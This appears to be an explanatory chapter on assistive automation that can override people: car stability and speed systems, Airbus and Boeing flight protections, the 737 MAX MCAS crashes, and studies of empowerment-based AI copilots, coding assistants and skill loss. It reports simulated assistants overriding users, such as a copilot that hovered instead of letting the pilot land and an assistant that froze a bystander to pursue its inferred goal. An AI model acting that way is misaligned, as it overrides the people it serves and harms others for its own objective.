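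NHTSA allows manufacturers to fit a switch that turns electronic stability control (ESC) off. Drivers may have good reasons to use it, for example when the car is stuck in sand, has snow chains on or is on a racetrack. Except in some low-speed four-wheel-drive modes, ESC must come back on whenever the driver restarts the car, so a driver who turned it off to get out of sand doesn't have to remember to turn it on again. A warning light must stay on while ESC is off.

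European Union law makes speed and lane assistance easier to overrule. Since July 2024, all new cars registered there have needed a system that alerts the driver or resists the accelerator when the car exceeds the speed limit. Drivers can go faster by pressing the accelerator normally, and they can overrule the lane-keeping system by steering. They can also switch both systems off until the car is next started.

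The difference makes sense because electronic stability control (ESC) helps the car go where the driver is steering, so she rarely has reason to resist it. Speed assistance opposes what she is doing, and it may have misread a sign or failed to detect that she needs to get clear of a hazard.

### Limits that a pilot can or cannot push past

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. *Flight envelope protection* is software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. A key limit is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle usually gives more lift, but beyond a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

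In *normal law*, the standard mode of its flight software, the Airbus A320 has a hard limit on the angle of attack, so the pilot cannot stall the aircraft. When the angle passes a threshold, the position of the pilot's sidestick directly sets the angle. Pulling the stick fully back gives at most the largest angle the software allows, and releasing it returns the aircraft to the threshold.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have a soft limit. The control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can overpower it. Like the handle in the air hockey game, the column lets the pilot feel when the assistant is opposing a command.

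The argument for a hard limit is that a pilot in an emergency may need all the lift the wing can safely give but have no time to judge how much that is. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back. A pilot with a soft limit has to judge how hard to pull, and may get it wrong when frightened.

The argument for a soft limit is that designers set limits in advance and cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot who is otherwise certain to hit something may reasonably prefer to risk a stall or damage to the aircraft. The rising force also lets the pilot feel where the limit is, which a stick that moves freely does not.

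Choosing between hard and soft limits would require knowing how often pilots wrongly exceed a soft limit and how often a hard limit stops a pilot who is right. Accident reports cannot supply these numbers, because when a protection prevents a stall, the flight usually lands normally and nobody writes a report.

### The last seconds of US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an A320 struck a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the flight software had both protected the captain from a stall and weakened his last commands.

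The aircraft kept its stall protection partly because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, shortly after the bird strike. The crew never reached that step in their checklist. The NTSB found that if he had waited for it, the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law, the flight-control mode that includes stall protection.

The captain meant to keep a safe speed margin, but for the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum speed for that margin. A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack, so the protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. From about 100 feet, he pulled back on the stick to raise the nose and soften the landing, a manoeuvre called a *flare*. He held the stick fully back for the last two seconds.

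Airbus simulated the descent and found that the software had weakened these nose-up commands. At touchdown, the aircraft's angle of attack was between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for its weight and flap setting. The A320's software has features that can reduce the pilot's nose-up commands before the aircraft reaches this maximum. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote in its account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, that the protection "inhibited the flare".

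The aircraft came down at 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) per second, and the impact damaged the rear of the fuselage, which let in water. The NTSB also found that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance for its weight and flap setting at that time, so the other 3.5 degrees would not necessarily have softened the landing. It found too that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall, which could have been much worse just above the river.

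No aircraft made the same landing without the protection, so the size of either effect is unknown. The landing was difficult in the investigation's simulator flights, even for pilots who knew the scenario in advance. They tried to reach the water on a path 0.5 degrees below horizontal, but in 11 of 12 usable attempts the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees below, compared with 3.4 in the real landing. In the other attempt, an Airbus test pilot achieved 0.2 degrees by approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed fall.

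This suggests that low speed was a larger problem than the software. The NTSB likewise concluded that the captain's difficulty keeping his intended speed contributed to trouble with the flare, the fast descent and the damage.

The aircraft also gave him little warning that he was slow. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but warnings about nearby ground take priority, and 15 of those went off during the last 300 feet. His display showed the low speed, but he was concentrating on where to land. He could not feel the low speed through the stick, whereas a column that stiffened near the limit might have alerted him. Airbus's training did not cover how the software could weaken nose-up commands, and the NTSB recommended that airlines teach this to pilots.

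### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing said MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the earlier 737, not to prevent stalls.

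On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, as Australia's transport safety bureau records in *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed several causes, including a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor, gaps in pilot training, poor safety oversight and the design of MCAS. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

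The original MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor kept reading too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could raise it again with an electric switch on the control column that moves the stabiliser. But according to an FAA review published by the Senate Commerce Committee, releasing this switch reset MCAS, so it pushed the nose down again after each correction. MCAS did not treat the pilots' resistance as evidence, unlike the robot that tried to steer people to another bottle, which gave in to those who insisted.

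Pulling back on the column, the most natural way for a pilot to resist MCAS, did not stop it. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) cites a finding by international regulators that, on every earlier Boeing airliner, moving the column was enough to stop a stabiliser that was moving by itself. MCAS bypassed this safeguard because Boeing intended it to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up.

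The crews could still turn off electric power to the stabiliser and move it with a hand wheel. Another Lion Air crew had done this when the same fault occurred on the same aircraft the evening before, and had landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not turn off the power. The Ethiopian crew did, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel very hard to turn. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

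The safe landing shows that a crew could survive the fault, but one success and two crashes are too few to estimate what share of crews would have. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while several things went wrong at once.

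### The best action for a false reading

Lowering the nose is a sensible response to a dangerously high angle of attack. MCAS lowered it when the angle was normal because the sensor reading was wrong, and the result was disastrous. Obeying the pilots would have been safer, for the same reason that obedience protected people from the robot with a programming error in Carey's model.

Even a reliable sensor can be a poor basis for an override if the danger is rare. Suppose an aircraft really comes close to a stall on one flight in 100,000, and a sensor gives a falsely high reading equally often. Half of all warnings are then false. Suppose also that pilots left alone recover from 90 percent of real near-stalls, and that they cope with 80 percent of the occasions on which the system wrongly pushes the nose down. Assume that the system always succeeds when the danger is real. For every 1,000 warnings,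 the results are:

| Basis for the warning | False warnings | Aircraft lost if the system leaves the pilots in control | Aircraft lost if the system pushes the nose down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Two sensors that agree | 0.01 | 100 | Almost none |

With one sensor, overriding the pilots doubles the losses, even though the system outperforms them whenever the danger is real. With two sensors that fail independently, both read falsely high on only one flight in 10 billion, so overriding the pilots becomes much safer than obeying them. Repeating the command does not make up for a missing second sensor, because a stuck sensor gives the system the same wrong reading each time.

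Boeing's redesigned software compares the aircraft's two sensors. If they differ by more than a set amount, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and tells the crew. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the system leaves the decision to the pilots. The FAA also required an alert when the sensors disagree, one of four design changes listed in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

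A second sensor would not help if ice, for example, made both fail in the same way. The FAA (2022) therefore treated the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movements as separate safety issues. The revised MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the nose with the column alone.

According to AviationPros, the international regulators who reviewed the original MAX recommended that manufacturers remove hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots to rescue the aircraft. Pilots can still have the final say under this approach. They could permanently overrule MCAS on the original MAX only if they diagnosed the fault and found the right switches in time, but they can keep control of the revised aircraft by pulling back, as a pilot would do anyway when the nose drops.

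## Assistants that keep a person's options open

Most of the assistants so far either work out what the person is trying to do or steer towards an outcome that their designers consider good. An assistant can instead try to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is researchers' term for her ability to bring about different outcomes, and leave her to choose between them. A copilot trained partly to do this doubled people's success rate in a landing game, and programmers preferred a coding assistant based on the same idea to one that made longer suggestions. Neither study tested what people could do alone afterwards. In trials of ordinary chat assistants, programmers who had AI help learned less about the code they produced.

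### Options measured in bits

Empowerment is the information that a person's actions carry about the future state of the world:

empowerment = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once her action is known

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The standard definition assumes that she chooses her actions in whatever way makes the difference largest.

Suppose she has four buttons, and each reliably opens the door to a different room. If she is equally likely to press any of them, there are log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. With two buttons and two rooms, it is 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable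 states a person can reach.

Varied outcomes add to the person's empowerment only if her choice affects which one occurs. If the machine ignores the buttons and opens one of the four doors at random, her empowerment is 0, because knowing her choice removes no uncertainty about which door opens. Duplicate outcomes don't add to empowerment either. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more options than opening the right two.

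### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du and colleagues first simulated a person who was trying to reach a goal on a grid but could not move the heavy blocks around her. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. It either inferred the goal from her movements or moved blocks to increase her empowerment. When she started in the centre with a block on each side, the results were:

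| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When the list of goals was short and correct, inference worked better because the person reached the goal sooner. When the list was wrong or very long, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further evidence of their goal, so the assistant never corrected its mistake.

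Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the earlier copilot studies. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. The computer simulated ten random sequences of actions from the craft's current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. The copilot received the usual reward for landing plus a small bonus for states with more variation, so the experiment did not test empowerment on its own.

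With this copilot, people landed successfully in 33 percent of games, compared with 17 percent with a copilot trained without the bonus (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging from their comments, the copilot made the craft easier to guide by slowing and steadying it, but also took away some of their sideways control, which may explain why the ratings were not further apart.

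When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing. This is a basic problem with the rule, because a craft can reach fewer places once it has landed.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

A coding assistant can write a long block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

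To train the assistant, the researchers cut finished programs at random points and use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the real continuation. They give the model only the code so far, not the problem the code is meant to solve. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 30 percent. Multiplying them in turn gives cumulative probabilities of 95, 86, 81 and 24 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

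A token cannot carry more information about the finished program than there was uncertainty about the token itself. Typing predictable text is therefore a low-empowerment action, and the assistant might as well do it. But the method finds points of uncertainty, and only some of these are important decisions. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", yet the program works the same way with any of them.

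Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems with language models playing the programmer. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code. These are the results for an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with two different simulated programmers:

| Assistant | Solved, Gemma programmer | Suggestions accepted | Solved, Llama programmer | Suggestions accepted |
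|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at decisions | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |

Short suggestions alone do not explain the gain. The programmer accepted many suggestions from the untrained assistant with a limit of 10 tokens, but solved far fewer problems with it. The paper's headline improvement of 192 percent is over an assistant trained to imitate the programmer's next tokens. With the Llama programmer, the improvement over the untrained assistant was 66 percent. Ellis and colleagues do not report how many problems the simulated programmers solved alone, so these figures only compare assistants with one another.

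Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the new assistant and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens. The participants did not know which was which.

| | Stops at decisions | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
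| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would enjoy using the new assistant more (p = 0.015). They accepted a higher share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with about 21 for the other assistant, judging by the averages. The difference in reading was larger, with roughly 9,000 characters of suggestions instead of 27,000. People may therefore have liked the new assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an untrained assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions would have tested this.

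The version people used was also less cautious than the simulated one, with a threshold of about 6 percent instead of 80. In the example, it would have written the fourth token too. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. They do not report whether participants solved more problems with either assistant, or what participants could do without one afterwards.

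### What programmers learn when an assistant writes the code

The strongest controlled evidence on learning comes from a trial of an ordinary chat assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without AI. All wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Both groups had instructions and web search, and the AI group also had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

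The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and largest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. However, everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

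Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the difference to the errors programmers had to resolve themselves. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Learners in the driving experiments similarly needed to see the results of their own steering.

People used the assistant in very different ways:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
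|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, much the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people in such studies choose their own style of use, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. To test whether the style itself matters, researchers would have to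 assign styles at random, with larger groups than the two to seven people per style in this study.

That quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not show whether the difference would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study that quizzed 55 programming students about their coding twice, 48 hours apart. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the coding (0.89 compared with 0.69 out of 1) but lower on the quiz, by the same amount both times. Twelve of the 29 students with ChatGPT could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 without it.

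AI help does not always reduce learning, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test, and the advantage remained a week later. One possible reason is that an AI can explain a topic to someone writing about it, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without reading any explanation.

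None of these trials tested an assistant that stops at decisions. Such an assistant would leave the programmer more to do than one that writes whole solutions, but it could still hinder a beginner. It would write the standard way to start an operation in Trio, because a language model can predict that code, yet a newcomer may need to practise writing it. The empowerment measure would not include this loss, because it counts what she can bring about while the assistant is running. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead defines people as empowered when they act according to their own values, and it does not treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. A programmer who expects to check AI-written code for a living may consider that loss disempowering.

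### Options she does not want

The copilot kept the craft's options open by hovering, but this prevented the one outcome the pilot wanted. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the problem by distinguishing the control a person could exercise from the control she actually exercises. For example, a hiker on a peak can choose among many trails, but she has to walk down one to get anywhere.

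Ji and colleagues also proved when it is useful to have many options before the task is known. In a world with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a later task if the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. If some tasks are much more likely than others, a highly empowered state may give no benefit.

Suppose a robot can move a wheelchair user to a shelf with four cups or to one with two. The larger shelf gives her 2 bits and the smaller one 1. If she is equally likely to want any of the six cups, the larger shelf has the one she wants 67 percent of the time. But if she wants one cup on the smaller shelf 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2 percent of the time, the larger shelf has the one she wants only 8 percent of the time. An assistant that accounted for her habits would take her to the smaller shelf.

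In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose counting the goals a person can attain instead of the states her actions can distinguish. They square the chance of attaining each goal, add up the squares and take the logarithm. Two goals she can attain with certainty give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Four goals with a 50 percent chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so a few dependable options can score higher than many doubtful ones.

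This makes the measure more sensible, but it still gives every possible goal the same weight, so it would choose the larger shelf too. Heitzig and Potham weight goals equally on purpose, because people's goals change and an assistant can misjudge them. Their argument is strongest when the assistant knows little about the person. Du and colleagues found that goal inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

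### Options taken from someone else

An assistant can also give its user more options by reducing another person's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, mention a coding assistant whose changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work. They studied the problem in simulated grids, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued a separate goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened:

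| What the assistant could do | Assistant increased the user's empowerment | Assistant pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection therefore applies to both kinds of assistant, but the two most capable assistants did much less harm when they increased empowerment than when they pursued a goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with its inference about the user. The empowerment calculation already assumed that she would move at random, so freezing her offered less advantage. Some harm came from doing nothing, as in one layout where the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there because the user never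 needed that square.

One possible remedy is for the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. Her empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A sum also allows large inequalities, since 4 bits for the user and none for the bystander count the same as 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to whoever has less:

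combined power = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−bits))

This simplest version gives a value of 1 when two people have 2 bits each, but about −0.09 when one has 4 bits and the other has none. It would protect the bystander better than a plain sum, but would probably be worse for the user. The paper is theoretical, so it does not measure how much worse, or show whether people would keep using an assistant that held back for someone else's sake.
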